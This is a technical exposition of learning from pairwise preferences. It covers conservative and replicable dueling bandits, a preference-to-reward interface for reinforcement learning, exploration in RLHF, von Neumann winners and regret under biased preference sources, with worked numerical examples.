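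As a measure of harm, the score barely distinguishes a bad novel from a disastrous one, because it can't fall below zero. A gap of 4 gives a score of 0.018 and a gap of 8 gives 0.0003. The rule also applies only to totals, so a visitor may still see two poor novels after enough good rounds. Deb and colleagues leave open how to impose the rule on every pair.

### Fallbacks that still teach

The rule counts only the better novel of each pair, so any pair that contains the baseline is safe. When the librarian is too uncertain to leave the baseline out, he can therefore choose its partner for the information it provides. Deb and colleagues pick the survivor with the largest q relative to the baseline. Showing the baseline next to itself would also be safe, but the librarian would learn nothing from that round.

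By the triangle inequality, the q of the rejected pair is at most the sum of its two novels' q relative to the baseline. At least one of these is half the total or more, so the fallback pair keeps at least half the uncertainty of the rejected pair. The earlier argument about the determinant then applies to every round, and the sum of all the c up to round T is at most

G(T) = 4β′√(2dT ln(1 + 4L²T/(λd))),

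where β′ is the larger of B/2 and β at round T.

This also limits the number of fallbacks. Let s_min be the lowest score the baseline can have. Each round adds at least α × s_min to the budget before c/4 is subtracted, and the subtractions up to round t total at most G(t)/4, so a fallback can happen in round t only if 4α × s_min × t < G(t). The left side grows in proportion to t and the right side grows roughly like √t, so fallbacks stop after some finite round N.

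The baseline's share of a fallback pair adds at most half the largest baseline gap, D, to the regret. The total regret is at most G(T) + ½DN, which is of order

d√T/κ + D × d²/(κ²α² × s_min²),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The abstract of *Conservative Dueling Bandits* gives the first term as d√(T/κ), but the theorem proves only d√T/κ. For differences of up to 4, that changes the factor from about 7.5 to 57.

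The second term, which accounts for caution, doesn't grow with T, but it can be very large. With ten features, differences of up to 2, α = 0.05 and a lowest baseline score of 0.4, the expression d²/(κ²α² × s_min²) is about 23 million. For runs shorter than that, the theorem guarantees safety but barely limits how often the method falls back.

The method also requires the baseline's score in every round. This is a strong assumption, but Deb and colleagues show that upper and lower bounds on the score are enough. The librarian uses the upper bound when he considers a new pair and the lower bound when he credits a fallback. He can use 1/2 and s_min as these bounds in every round, which requires only a limit on how far the baseline can be behind the best novel. The theorem's bounds don't change, but the budget grows more slowly. In the example, a candidate pair with c = 1 would need 12 earlier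 fallbacks instead of 7. Bounds estimated from data have to hold simultaneously for the actual set of novels in every round, so a confidence interval for the baseline's average win rate is not enough.

### Utilities that are not weighted sums

A second algorithm by Deb and colleagues, BTIGW-BC, replaces the ellipsoid with any online prediction method whose errors on the displayed pairs have a known bound. Accurate predictions for those pairs don't by themselves show that the pairs have high utility. Suppose two novels each have a score of 1/4, and visitors choose each one half the time. A utility function that gives both a score of 2/5 predicts the same choices. If the baseline's score is 2/5 and α is 1/4, the rule requires a score of at least 0.3, so an analyst who trusts the second function would wrongly consider the pair safe.

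BTIGW-BC avoids this by controlling which pairs it collects. It draws novels at random, with lower probabilities for those that seem further behind the best. Its fallback is to pair the baseline with one novel drawn this way. This ties the total regret to prediction errors on the pairs that visitors see. The algorithm can't certify each pair separately, so it requires its budget to cover a bound on that total regret.

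### Simulated visitors

Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on 50 simulated problems, each lasting 10,000 rounds. They compared the algorithms with their unconstrained counterparts, Maximum-Informative-Pair and BT-IGW, and with always choosing the baseline. The safety ratio is the total score of the better item in each displayed pair divided by the baseline's total, and the rule requires this ratio to stay at or above 1 − α.

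| | Weighted sums | General utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Features, items per round | 10, 50 | 5, 40 |
| Share of items better than the baseline | 14% | 10% |
| Required safety ratio | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Unconstrained: mean ratio early on | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Unconstrained: rounds below the requirement | about 100 | about 190 |
| Conservative: lowest mean ratio | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Conservative: regret relative to unconstrained | 1.39 | 2.69 |
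| Baseline only: regret relative to unconstrained | about 4.9 | about 6.6 |

The unconstrained algorithms broke the rule only in the first 1% to 2% of rounds. Avoiding these violations raised regret by 39% or 169%, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those early rounds do. When the rule was looser or there were fewer items, the conservative algorithm for general utilities did at least as well as the unconstrained one.

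These results don't test the guarantees. For weighted sums, Deb and colleagues multiplied β by 0.05 for the conservative algorithm and by 0.02 for the unconstrained one, factors they chose using separate simulations. This made the ellipsoid far smaller than the one in the proof, and they acknowledge that the safety they report is empirical. The ratios are also averages over the 50 problems, which could hide violations in individual runs. The simulated visitors all followed the assumed model. If real visitors share a bias, the ellipsoid can exclude the true weights however many answers the librarian collects.

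### Showing the same pairs twice

Even with a valid ellipsoid, two librarians who run the same method on different visitors will soon show different pairs, because each choice of pair depends on earlier answers. Once the method works well, most pairs it shows are nearly tied, so the answers are nearly random. This makes the data hard to audit and the conclusions hard to reproduce.

*Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) requires two runs to show the same pairs in the same order with probability at least 1 − ρ. The runs share a random seed but receive independent answers. For weighted sums, the method updates its estimate only occasionally and rounds it to a grid positioned by the shared seed, so two slightly different estimates usually round to the same point.

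Rounding moves the estimate away from the best fit, so the radius must grow to keep the upper estimates valid. If there are at most M updates, it grows by a factor of 1 + dM/(ρ − 2δ). With ten features, ten updates, ρ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the factor is about 557. The regret bound rises from order d√T/κ to d³√T/(κρ), and nobody has shown whether an increase this large is necessary.

For a fixed list of K items, the two methods rank items by their average win rate against the items still under consideration. This average can mislead if the preferences don't come from a single utility scale. Suppose item 1 beats item 2 55% of the time and item 3 80% of the time, while item 2 beats item 3 95% of the time. Item 1 beats both others, but item 2 has the higher average. One method therefore removes only one item at a time, the one with the lowest average, and its regret bound grows with K⁴/ρ². The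 other assumes that such reversals can't happen, which lets it remove several items at once and reduces the factor to K²/ρ².

The researchers tested the second method on answers from a language model. The items were six ways of summarising a Wikipedia article, one for each combination of three audiences and two lengths. A separate instance of the model compared the summaries while playing a humanities student who prefers long ones. With ρ = 0.25, two runs showed identical pairs throughout in 79.5% of cases, against a target of 75%. Agreement fell to 29% without the rounding, and no two runs agreed with an earlier method that updates after every answer. These experiments also used tuned confidence widths, so the agreement is an empirical result, like the safety of the conservative algorithms.

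## Turning comparisons into rewards for a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, each choice can change what is possible later, whereas the librarian's choice of two novels had no effect on which novels he could show next. An agent starts in some state and takes an action, which leads, perhaps partly by chance, to a new state. After H such steps the episode ends. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a reward is the utility of a step or of a whole episode. The agent doesn't know at first where its actions lead, so it runs many episodes and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Its decision loss is the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the policy it settles on.

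Standard algorithms for this task need numerical rewards. Wang and colleagues ask how much harder the task becomes when people only compare trajectories. They show that a standard algorithm still works if it receives accurate enough rewards, and they build a component, the preference-to-reward interface, to supply them.

### The interface, line by line

Suppose a robot tidies a kitchen, and its owner compares recordings of its work. The interface handles the robot's requests for rewards as follows.

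1. Before learning starts, run one episode with random actions and keep the recording as the reference trajectory, τ₀. Start with a confidence set that contains every reward function considered possible.
2. When the learning algorithm requests a reward for a trajectory τ, return the stored label if τ already has one.
3. Otherwise, compute the lead r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every reward function r in the confidence set. If the highest and lowest leads are less than 2ε₀ apart, return the lead under any function in the set.
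4. If they are further apart, ask the owner to compare τ with τ₀ m times, and record how often τ wins.
5. Invert the link function. The label is the lead, between −H and H, whose predicted win rate is closest to the recorded one.
6. Remove every reward function that fits the measured labels badly. For a function to stay in the set, the squared differences between its leads and those labels must add up to at most ε₀²/4.

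Let ε₀ be 0.05. If every function in the set puts a new trajectory's lead between 0.30 and 0.38, the interface can return 0.33 without asking anyone. If the leads range from 0.1 to 0.6, the owner has to make comparisons. Under a logistic link, a trajectory that wins 57.4% of these comparisons gets the label ln(0.574/0.426), or about 0.30.

Labels are measured against a reference trajectory whose own reward, r(τ₀), is unknown, so every label is too low by that same amount. This doesn't change which policy is best. The interface can also label single steps instead of whole trajectories, but then the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if all episodes have the same length, as they do here. Otherwise, subtracting a constant from every step would make long episodes look better or worse than they are.

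The owner compares only things the robot has actually done, so they never have to judge imaginary options like a flat with perfect quiet and no light. Wang and colleagues also consider two simpler designs. In the first, the owner judges every trajectory, so the workload grows with the number of episodes and training keeps pausing for answers. In the second, the analyst learns the whole reward function beforehand, but the robot must first visit everything that might matter, which is at least as hard as the original task. With the interface, the learning algorithm controls where the robot goes, and the owner makes comparisons only when a label is too uncertain.

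### From reward tolerance to the number of comparisons

An algorithm is g(ε)-robust if, with the usual high probability, it still finds a policy with a loss of at most ε when every reward it receives may be wrong by up to g(ε).

For example, suppose there are few enough states and actions to list in a table, and each step's label is off by at most ε/(4H). The total for any policy is then off by at most ε/4. If the algorithm finds a policy within ε/2 of the best according to the labels, that policy's true loss is at most ε/2 + 2 × ε/4 = ε. Tabular algorithms are therefore ε/(4H)-robust if they run long enough to find such a policy.

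Setting ε₀ = g(ε)/2 makes the interface accurate enough. The proof depends on the eluder dimension d, which measures how complex the set of possible reward functions is. It is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which, for each trajectory, some function is nearly right about all the earlier ones but clearly wrong about that one. For weighted sums, d is roughly the number of features plus one, where the extra one allows for the unknown level. For a table, d is roughly the number of state-action pairs.

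Suppose each measured label is within ε₀/(4√d) of the true lead.

- **The true function stays in the set.** Over d measured trajectories, its squared errors add up to at most d × ε₀²/(16d) = ε₀²/16, which is below the limit of ε₀²/4.
- **Labels returned without a query are accurate.** The true function is in the set, and all functions in the set agree to within 2ε₀, so the error is at most 2ε₀ = g(ε).
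- **The owner has to judge at most d trajectories.** A query happens only if two functions in the set disagree by at least 2ε₀, so one of them is wrong by at least ε₀. Yet that function fits all the earlier labels, which puts it within ε₀/2 + ε₀/4 of the truth on the earlier trajectories taken together. By the definition of d, this can't happen more than d times.

It remains to choose m. By Hoeffding's inequality, the win rate in m independent comparisons is within √(ln(2d/δ)/(2m)) of the true probability, for all d trajectories at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing by the slope bound κ turns this into an error in reward. Requiring that error to be at most ε₀/(4√d) gives

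m = 8d ln(2d/δ)/(κ²ε₀²) = 32d ln(2d/δ)/(κ²g(ε)²).

With at most d trajectories to judge, the total number of comparisons is of order d²/(κ²g(ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. One factor of d comes from the number of trajectories and the other from the extra precision that keeps the true function in the set. The number of episodes is the same as for the robust algorithm with true rewards.

Wang and colleagues show that any algorithm can be made somewhat robust to reward errors by replacing each reward with a random draw of +2H or −2H whose average equals that reward. A small error in the reward then changes the probabilities of the draws only slightly. If the algorithm needs C episodes, it can tolerate errors of 1/C, and its probability of failure at most triples. But this can require many comparisons from the owner. If C grows like 1/ε², where ε is the target loss, the number of comparisons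 grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by 16.

### What halving the target loss costs

In the tabular setting, Wang and colleagues combine the interface with an existing optimistic algorithm, UCBVI-BF. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the combined method needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(κ²ε²) comparisons of single steps. Suppose the kitchen robot has 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps per episode. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so κ is about 0.197 under a logistic link. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

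| Target loss ε (out of a total of 5) | Tolerance for each label, ε/(4H) | Episodes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 20,000 | 4.1 million |
| 0.25 | 0.0125 | 80,000 | 16.6 million |
| 0.125 | 0.00625 | 320,000 | 66 million |

Each halving of the target loss halves the tolerance for the labels, so the number of comparisons quadruples.

The bound also implies about 200 times as many comparisons as episodes. The confidence set is unnecessary for a table this small, because the analyst could measure each of the 40 state-action pairs separately to within g(ε) and store the result. That would remove one factor of SA and reduce the number of comparisons from 4.1 million to about 100,000. The confidence set is useful when there are too many trajectories to measure separately and the reward of one provides information about the rewards of others.

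Even 100,000 comparisons is far too many for one owner, but rankings might help. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, ranking K trajectories provides about K/2 independent comparisons, so the number of queries falls by a factor of order K. Wang and colleagues suspect that this saving is an artefact of the model, because nobody would rank K/2 copies of the same two recordings independently.

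### An optimist who can't see the level

The interface treats the learning algorithm as a black box. Wang and colleagues also modify an algorithm directly to reduce the number of comparisons. The modified algorithm, preference-based OMLE, keeps a confidence set of reward functions and models of where actions lead that explain the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. In each round, it does the following:

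1. Among all policies and all pairs of reward function r and model in the set, find the combination with the highest expected total reward minus r(τ₀).
2. Run that policy and ask for a single comparison of the resulting trajectory with τ₀.
3. Collect more data on where actions lead, and update the confidence set.

The first step must subtract r(τ₀). Suppose the robot can produce trajectory x or y with certainty, many comparisons have shown that x's reward exceeds τ₀'s by 0.3, and two reward functions are still consistent with the comparisons.

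| | τ₀ | x | y | Lead of x | Lead of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Alternative | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An optimistic agent that chooses by level picks x, because the alternative function assigns it 0.9. The next comparison shows that x leads τ₀ by 0.3, which is consistent with both functions, so the agent picks x again and loses 0.1 in every round. If the agent chooses by lead over τ₀ instead, it picks y, which might lead by 0.4. If y's lead were smaller than that, comparisons with τ₀ would soon show it.

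As with any optimistic choice, if the confidence set contains the true functions, the loss is at most the amount by which the algorithm overstates the chosen policy's lead. Part of this overstatement comes from errors in the model of how actions change the state, and the rest from errors in the estimated reward difference between the trajectory and τ₀, which the comparisons measure.

When the analyst combines the interface with the ordinary version of this algorithm, whose tolerance is of order ε/√d, the number of comparisons grows like d³. The modified version reduces this growth to d, but the owner now makes a comparison in every round, so the number of comparisons also depends on how hard it is to learn where actions lead.

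### When no number of comparisons is enough

All these results require a known link function with a positive slope bound. Wang and colleagues give an example of each way this requirement can fail.

Suppose first that the owner's answers contain no errors and reveal only an order. The robot can wash the glasses by hand, which always gives an acceptable result, or use a faster method that is equally likely to give the best result or the worst. The owner prefers the best result to the acceptable one and the acceptable one to the worst, so the utilities could be (1, 0.9, 0) or (1, 0.1, 0). The faster method is worth 0.5 in both cases, so washing by hand is 0.4 better in the first case and 0.4 worse in the second. The robot can't learn which case it is in from further comparisons of results. Whichever method it uses, its expected loss could be 0.4 every time. Choosing by a coin toss reduces the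 expected loss to 0.2 in both cases.

One standard gamble at even chances would be enough to resolve this, but the interface can't offer one because each recording shows a single result without the chances that produced it.

The other example has noisy answers but an unknown link function. Result 1 beats result 2 in 70% of comparisons, result 2 beats result 3 in 80%, and result 1 beats result 3 in 90.3%. A logistic link fits these frequencies with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link that rises with slope 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and with slope 0.516 beyond it also fits them, with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The agent must choose between a safe action that always leads to result 2 and a risky one that leads to result 1 with probability 0.61 and result 3 with probability 0.39. (Wang and colleagues print these two probabilities the other way round, but then the safe action is better under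 both links.) The safe action is worth 0 under both links, while the risky action is worth −0.024 under the logistic link and 0.005 under the other, so the best action depends on the link.

A wrong choice here loses only about 1% of the range between the best and worst results. The loss can be much larger if the analyst knows only that the link is increasing. The analyst can then infer from the frequencies only that result 2 is closer to result 1 than to result 3, so result 2 could be anywhere in the upper half of the scale. A gamble with a 75% chance of result 1 could be better or worse than result 2 by almost a quarter of the range.

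### A wide range of rewards

If the slope bound κ is positive but tiny, the number of comparisons becomes very large, because the bounds for the interface grow with 1/κ². This factor is about 26 when the kitchen robot's owner compares single steps, and about 22,600 when she compares whole episodes worth up to 5. Each further unit of range multiplies it by about e², or 7.4.

More reliable answers can therefore make things worse. If the owner were ten times as sensitive to differences between single steps, 1/κ² would rise from 26 to about 4.9 million. For the designed pairs of flats, the same change reduced the number of questions by a factor of a hundred, because the analyst could keep the two flats close in utility. The interface, by contrast, compares everything with a trajectory of random actions, which good trajectories will soon beat almost every time.

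*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in training language models on human comparisons. Here the agent is the model, and a trajectory is its response to a prompt. If two responses have rewards 10 and 13 higher than a weak reference response, the reference would beat them about 45 times and 2 times in a million comparisons, so telling the two apart this way takes a huge number of comparisons. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 95% of the time.

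Their method, SE-POPO, replaces the reference as the model improves.

1. Fix a sampler, which is the version of the model that supplies the second response in each pair. At first this is the original model.
2. Train the model for a while to beat the sampler, with an exploration bonus based on the probability of winning rather than on reward.
3. Make the result the new sampler, and repeat about R times, where R is the range of rewards.

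While the best responses earn much more reward than the sampler's, they would beat them almost every time. A model that wins nearly as often must also be clearly better than the sampler, so each repetition raises the reward by a roughly constant amount. Once the sampler is good enough that the model's responses earn at most 1 more reward than its own, the shortfall in reward is at most 20R times the shortfall in win rate, and the exponential factor disappears.

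The number of comparisons is of order dR⁷/ε², leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the reward class. This was the first such bound that isn't exponential in R, but it improves on an exponential bound only when R is very large. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and e^R is about 22,000. Leaving out constants, R⁷ becomes smaller than e^R when R exceeds about 21.5, where the worst response would beat the best about once in two billion comparisons. The main theorem also assumes that the choice probability itself, not just the reward, is a weighted sum of d known features.

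In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 72.4% for iterative DPO and 73.0% for XPO, two existing methods. A separate test of the sampler supports the explanation better than these small gains do. After three rounds of iterative DPO, the model beat the original 91.2% of the time if both training responses came from the current model, and 89.4% if one came from the original. Win rates against this weak opponent showed little of the difference in average reward, which was −0.02 in the first case and −2.63 in the second. (The published table has these two averages the other way round, but the text and another table suggest this order.)

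Other methods still depend on the slope. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a regret bound of order √(d³T/κ) over T rounds. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases its exploration bonus on a confidence ellipsoid like the librarian's, whose radius contains 1/κ. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a local measure of the slope could replace the global bound. Ben Yahmed and colleagues have since done this in the leading term of their bound, but for choices that don't affect later rounds.

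### One judgement for a whole episode

The owner may find it easier to judge a whole episode than a single step, but then the robot has to work out which steps made the episode good. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies when this is feasible and gives an algorithm that needs on the order of C × d × H³/ε² episodes. Here d measures the complexity of the reward and value functions, and the coverability C measures how widely different policies spread over the possible states and actions. C is never larger than the number of state-action pairs and can be much smaller.

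The bound has the same form whether the agent observes a noisy total reward or a comparison, although the constant for comparisons depends on how sensitive the oracle is. The algorithm removes the unknown level by subtracting the estimated average reward of a reference policy, rather than the reward of one fixed trajectory. It also fits the rewards and the long-run values of actions jointly. If the analyst first fits a single reward model and then uses it to explore optimistically, the agent can get stuck and never collect the data that would correct the model.

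An agent that receives feedback only on whole episodes can still need exponentially many of them. In one family of two-step problems, an agent that observes the reward of each step needs about d²/ε² episodes, while an agent that observes only the total needs a number exponential in d, even if it knows where every action leads. Learning from comparisons of whole episodes is presumably no easier, since they reveal less than the totals do. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' polynomial bounds, because with such feedback the bounds depend on the eluder dimension for whole episodes, which can be exponentially large even if the rewards for single steps are simple.

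### When no utility function fits

A model with a utility function and a link function implies that preferences are transitive. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a decisive disadvantage of such models, because real preferences can form cycles.

Suppose a family compares three ways of arranging the kitchen. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. No utilities fit these answers, so there is no best arrangement in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues look instead for a von Neumann winner, which is a policy (possibly random) that wins at least half the time against every other policy. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) credits the concept to Dudík and co-authors in 2015, but Wang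 and colleagues point out that social choice theorists had studied it since the 1960s as "maximal lotteries".

A von Neumann winner always exists, because it is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy and the player whose result the oracle prefers wins. In the kitchen example, it picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. A, B and C each win half the time against this mixture. For A, the calculation is 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.5.

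The duality gap replaces the decision loss. For a policy π, it is the highest win rate any policy achieves against π, minus the lowest win rate π has against any policy. The mixture has a gap of 0. Always choosing A has a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, because C beats A 80% of the time.

If a utility function exists and the result of every action is certain, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest utility. With random results, the two can differ, because the von Neumann winner depends on how often a policy wins, not on how much better its results are. If the glass-washing robot's faster method gives the best result 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time, it beats washing by hand in 60% of comparisons and is the von Neumann winner. But if the best result has utility 1, washing by hand 0.9, and the worst result 0, the faster method's expected utility is only 0.6, which is 0.3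 less than washing by hand. If the chances of the best and worst results are even, both methods are von Neumann winners, and the concept gives no basis for choosing between them.

To learn a von Neumann winner when preferences depend only on the final state, Wang and colleagues run two learning algorithms in separate copies of the environment. After each pair of episodes, the oracle compares the two final states. The algorithm that reached the preferred state gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. Each algorithm must have low regret even if an adversary chooses the rewards, because the other algorithm's policy keeps changing. Their average play then approaches a von Neumann winner.

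For tables, this takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes and as many comparisons, where ε is now the duality gap. The slope bound doesn't appear, because the learner doesn't have to convert win rates into utilities. Halving the gap takes four times as many comparisons. If the environment is described by a weighted sum of d features instead of a table, the bound on comparisons is of order d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, and halving the gap takes 128 times as many.

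*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies the same concept to language models. When several groups disagree, *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) averages the margins by which each group prefers one option to another, then looks for a von Neumann winner of the averaged preferences. This doesn't require a common scale for the groups' utilities, but it treats equal margins in different groups as equally important.

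## When the people or models answering are systematically wrong

Repeating a question averages out random errors. But if everyone who judges the kitchen robot makes the same mistake, more answers only narrow the interval around a wrong number.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study how much such mistakes can cost. In each of K episodes, the robot runs its current policy and then a fixed reference policy, and M sources each report which of the two recordings they prefer. The sources may be people, reward models or automatic tests. An ideal oracle would prefer the robot's own run with probability p*, which follows from the true rewards through a known link function. Source m prefers it with probability pᵐ instead. The imperfection budget ω limits the total difference:

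Σ |pᵐ − p*| ≤ ω, summed over the K episodes, for every source m.

With ω = 10 and K = 10,000, a source may be off by 0.001 in every episode, or by 0.1 in 100 episodes and right in the rest.

The loss in an episode is the best policy's chance of beating the reference minus the chance for the policy the robot ran, so the regret over K episodes can't exceed K. Measuring regret in win probabilities avoids dividing by the slope bound κ. But as with the von Neumann winner, the policy that wins most often may not have the highest expected reward.

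### How an upper estimate fails

Suppose four people judge two ways for a robot to tidy. Method A truly beats the reference 70% of the time and method B 60%. A misprinted instruction sheet makes all four people too harsh on A, so it wins only 30% of the time. The robot starts with 20 trials of each method, and then someone corrects the sheet. Each person's deviations add up to 20 × 0.4 = 8, which is within a budget of 10.

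The robot then always picks the method with the higher upper estimate, which is the observed win rate after n trials plus 1.27/√n. With four answers per trial, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% probability that this margin covers the random noise in the answers for both methods in all 10,000 episodes.

If A has won 30% of its comparisons, its upper estimate is 0.3 + 0.284 = 0.584, below its true utility of 0.7. B's upper estimate is valid, so it never falls below B's true utility of 0.6. The robot therefore never tries A again and never receives the honest answers that would correct A's estimate. It loses 0.1 in almost every episode, or about 1,000 in total.

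An optimistic choice needs a valid upper estimate for the best option, and here that estimate fails. Allowing for bias as well as noise fixes this. If the total deviation is at most ω, bias shifts the average of n trials by at most ω/n. With ω = 10 and n = 20, adding 0.5 to A's upper estimate makes it valid again. The robot may also try B more times. If B wins 60% of its comparisons, the robot tries it up to about 330 times before its upper estimate falls below 0.7, compared with about 160 times if the margin covers only noise. The loss is therefore at most about 33.

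### Three rates

Shi and colleagues state that a learner that ignores the deviations can have regret at least of order ω√K. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order max(√(K/M), ω). Their own algorithm has regret of order √(K/M) + ω if the robot already knows where its actions lead. The table shows these rates for K = 10,000 and M = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Budget ω | Lower bound | Their algorithm | Ignoring the deviations (at most K) |
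|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 51 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 550 | 10,000 |

The first part of the lower bound comes from noise. With KM = 40,000 answers, nobody can reliably detect a difference in win rate much smaller than 1/√(KM) = 0.005, and losing 0.005 in each of 10,000 episodes adds up to 50.

The second part comes from bias. Suppose one method beats the reference 50.1% of the time and the other 50%, but the sources choose as if both were at 50%. The sources' deviations total at most 10. Their answers don't show which method is better, so on average the robot picks the worse one half the time and loses 5, or ω/2.

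A budget of 500 corresponds to a steady deviation of 0.05 in every episode. The regret then grows in proportion to K, and the average loss per episode settles near the size of the deviation. The average loss can approach zero only if the average deviation does too, which is a strong requirement when the deviation comes from lasting differences in taste or training.

A learner that ignores bias can do worse than the ω√K rate. In the tidying example, the loss grows in proportion to K, while the deviation needed to cause it grows only with the logarithm of K, through the noise margin. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) cites a similar earlier result for numerical rewards, in which corruption whose total grows only logarithmically can force a learner to take an attacker's preferred action in almost every round.

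The published argument for the ω√K lower bound is also incomplete. Shi and colleagues translate the problem into one with numerical rewards, then cite earlier work for the bound. One of the cited papers, *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), derives this rate as an upper bound for methods whose allowance for bias is too crude.

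### Giving less weight to unfamiliar choices

The allowance of ω/n works for a simple average because every trial counts equally. When options share features, one answer about an unfamiliar pair can move the estimate much further than a later answer about a familiar one. The librarian's margin for a pair is β × q, where the radius β is the same for every pair and q is larger for unfamiliar pairs.

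He et al. study rewards that an adversary may change by a total of C. Changing one reward by cᵢ shifts the estimate by at most |cᵢ| × qᵢ, measured in units of the radius. Since q can be of order 1 at first, earlier methods added an amount of order C to β. That makes the upper estimates valid again but far too loose. For an option tried n times, q is about 1/√n, so the extra margin is C/√n instead of C/n. With C = 10 and n = 100, the margin is 1 instead of 0.1. Over K rounds, these margins add up to C√K.

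He and colleagues instead give each observation the weight

wᵢ = min(1, h/qᵢ),

where h is a threshold. The changes to the rewards now add at most Σ |cᵢ|wᵢqᵢ ≤ hC to the radius. With d features and h = √d/C, this is √d, about as much as the noise already requires.

The regret is of order β times the sum of the q, and β is of order √d. The sum has two parts:

- In rounds with full weight, the q add up to at most order √(dK), as they did for the librarian.
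- In rounds with reduced weight, w = h/q, so q = wq²/h. The determinant argument limits the sum of wq² to order d, so these q add up to at most order d/h = √d × C.

Multiplying by √d gives √K + dC, so the bias adds to the regret without multiplying √K. Existing lower bounds show that neither term can be much smaller.

For two features and C = 10, the threshold h is about 0.14. An observation with q = 0.7 gets a weight of 0.2, so changing its reward by 1 shifts the estimate by at most 0.14 instead of 0.7. The weights depend on how unfamiliar the choice was, not on the answer, so they don't detect errors, and honest answers about unfamiliar options also get less weight.

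Shi and colleagues adapt this idea to comparisons of whole episodes. Their algorithm fits a reward function to the weighted answers, keeps a confidence set of comparison functions, and picks the policy with the highest upper estimate of its win rate against the reference.

### More judges, same bias

Averaging M independent answers reduces the standard deviation from at most 0.5 to at most 0.5/√M, which is 0.25 for four people and 0.05 for a hundred. The systematic error of the average is the average of the individual systematic errors. If two people overrate a method by 0.1 and two underrate it by 0.1, their errors cancel, but if all four make the same error because they read the same misprinted sheet, the average has that error too.

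More judges can make an invalid estimate worse. With a hundred people instead of four, the noise margin after 20 trials would shrink from 0.284 to 0.057, and A's upper estimate would fall from 0.584 to 0.357. With an algorithm that allows for the budget, increasing the sources from 4 to 400 lowers the rate from 60 to 15, but no number of sources can bring it below 10.

The gain from more sources also requires their random errors to be independent. People who discuss the recordings before answering, or several copies of the same language model, may provide little more information than a single source.

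### When the assumed budget is too small

The weights and the radius both depend on ω, which is probably unknown. Shi and colleagues suggest replacing it with a guess, ω̄. If the true budget is at most ω̄, the guarantee holds with ω̄ in place of ω. If it is larger, the confidence set may exclude the truth, and the only guarantee left is that the regret can't exceed K. They recommend ω̄ = √(K/M), which is 50 here. This keeps the regret on the order of √(K/M) for any true budget up to 50.

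The guarantee disappears abruptly, but the loss may not jump. Suppose the robot starts by trying each method 40 times and the sheet is wrong throughout, so the deviations total 16. With ω̄ = 10, A's upper estimate is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.75, which happens to be valid because the noise margin covers the rest of the bias. With ω̄ = 2, the estimate is 0.55, and the robot permanently stops using A.

Choosing a very large ω̄ also has a drawback, and He and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid the trade-off. If an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R when the rewards are uncorrupted, some problem with corruption of order R/d makes its regret grow in proportion to K. This result applies to an adversary who sees the learner's choice before deciding whether to interfere. If the adversary must decide beforehand, an existing method can turn an algorithm for a known corruption budget into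 one for an unknown budget.

### Checking the guarantee

The claim that the confidence set contains the truth requires that the link function is correct, the true rewards belong to the class the algorithm searches, the algorithm finds the best fit exactly, and the assumed budget is large enough. Under these conditions, the argument is sound apart from constants. Two win probabilities never differ by more than 1, so the deviations add at most a fixed multiple of ω to the squared distance between the fitted and true comparison functions.

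The budget condition is restrictive because Shi and colleagues require it to hold whatever the robot does. They describe each source as using its own reward function. If that function never changed, the robot could keep repeating the behaviour the source misjudges most, so no deviation could exceed ω/K, or 0.001 here, without breaking the budget, at least where results are certain. Larger deviations are possible only if the source's errors change over time, which the paper also allows.

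The proof has a gap between the confidence set and the upper estimate. As printed, the exploration bonus is the largest amount by which any function in the set exceeds the fitted win probability, multiplied by a weight of at most one half. If the fitted value is 0.5 and the highest value the set allows is 0.7, the upper estimate is at most 0.6, although the true value may be 0.7. The proof assumes that the bonus covers the whole difference. Removing the weight would make the upper estimate valid.

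The proof also doesn't fully derive the additive ω. The squared radius contains a term proportional to ω, and summing the margins in the usual way would turn it into regret of order √(ωK), which is about 316 here, not 10. Shi and colleagues cite the earlier weighting argument for the improvement but don't work it out for their own weights.

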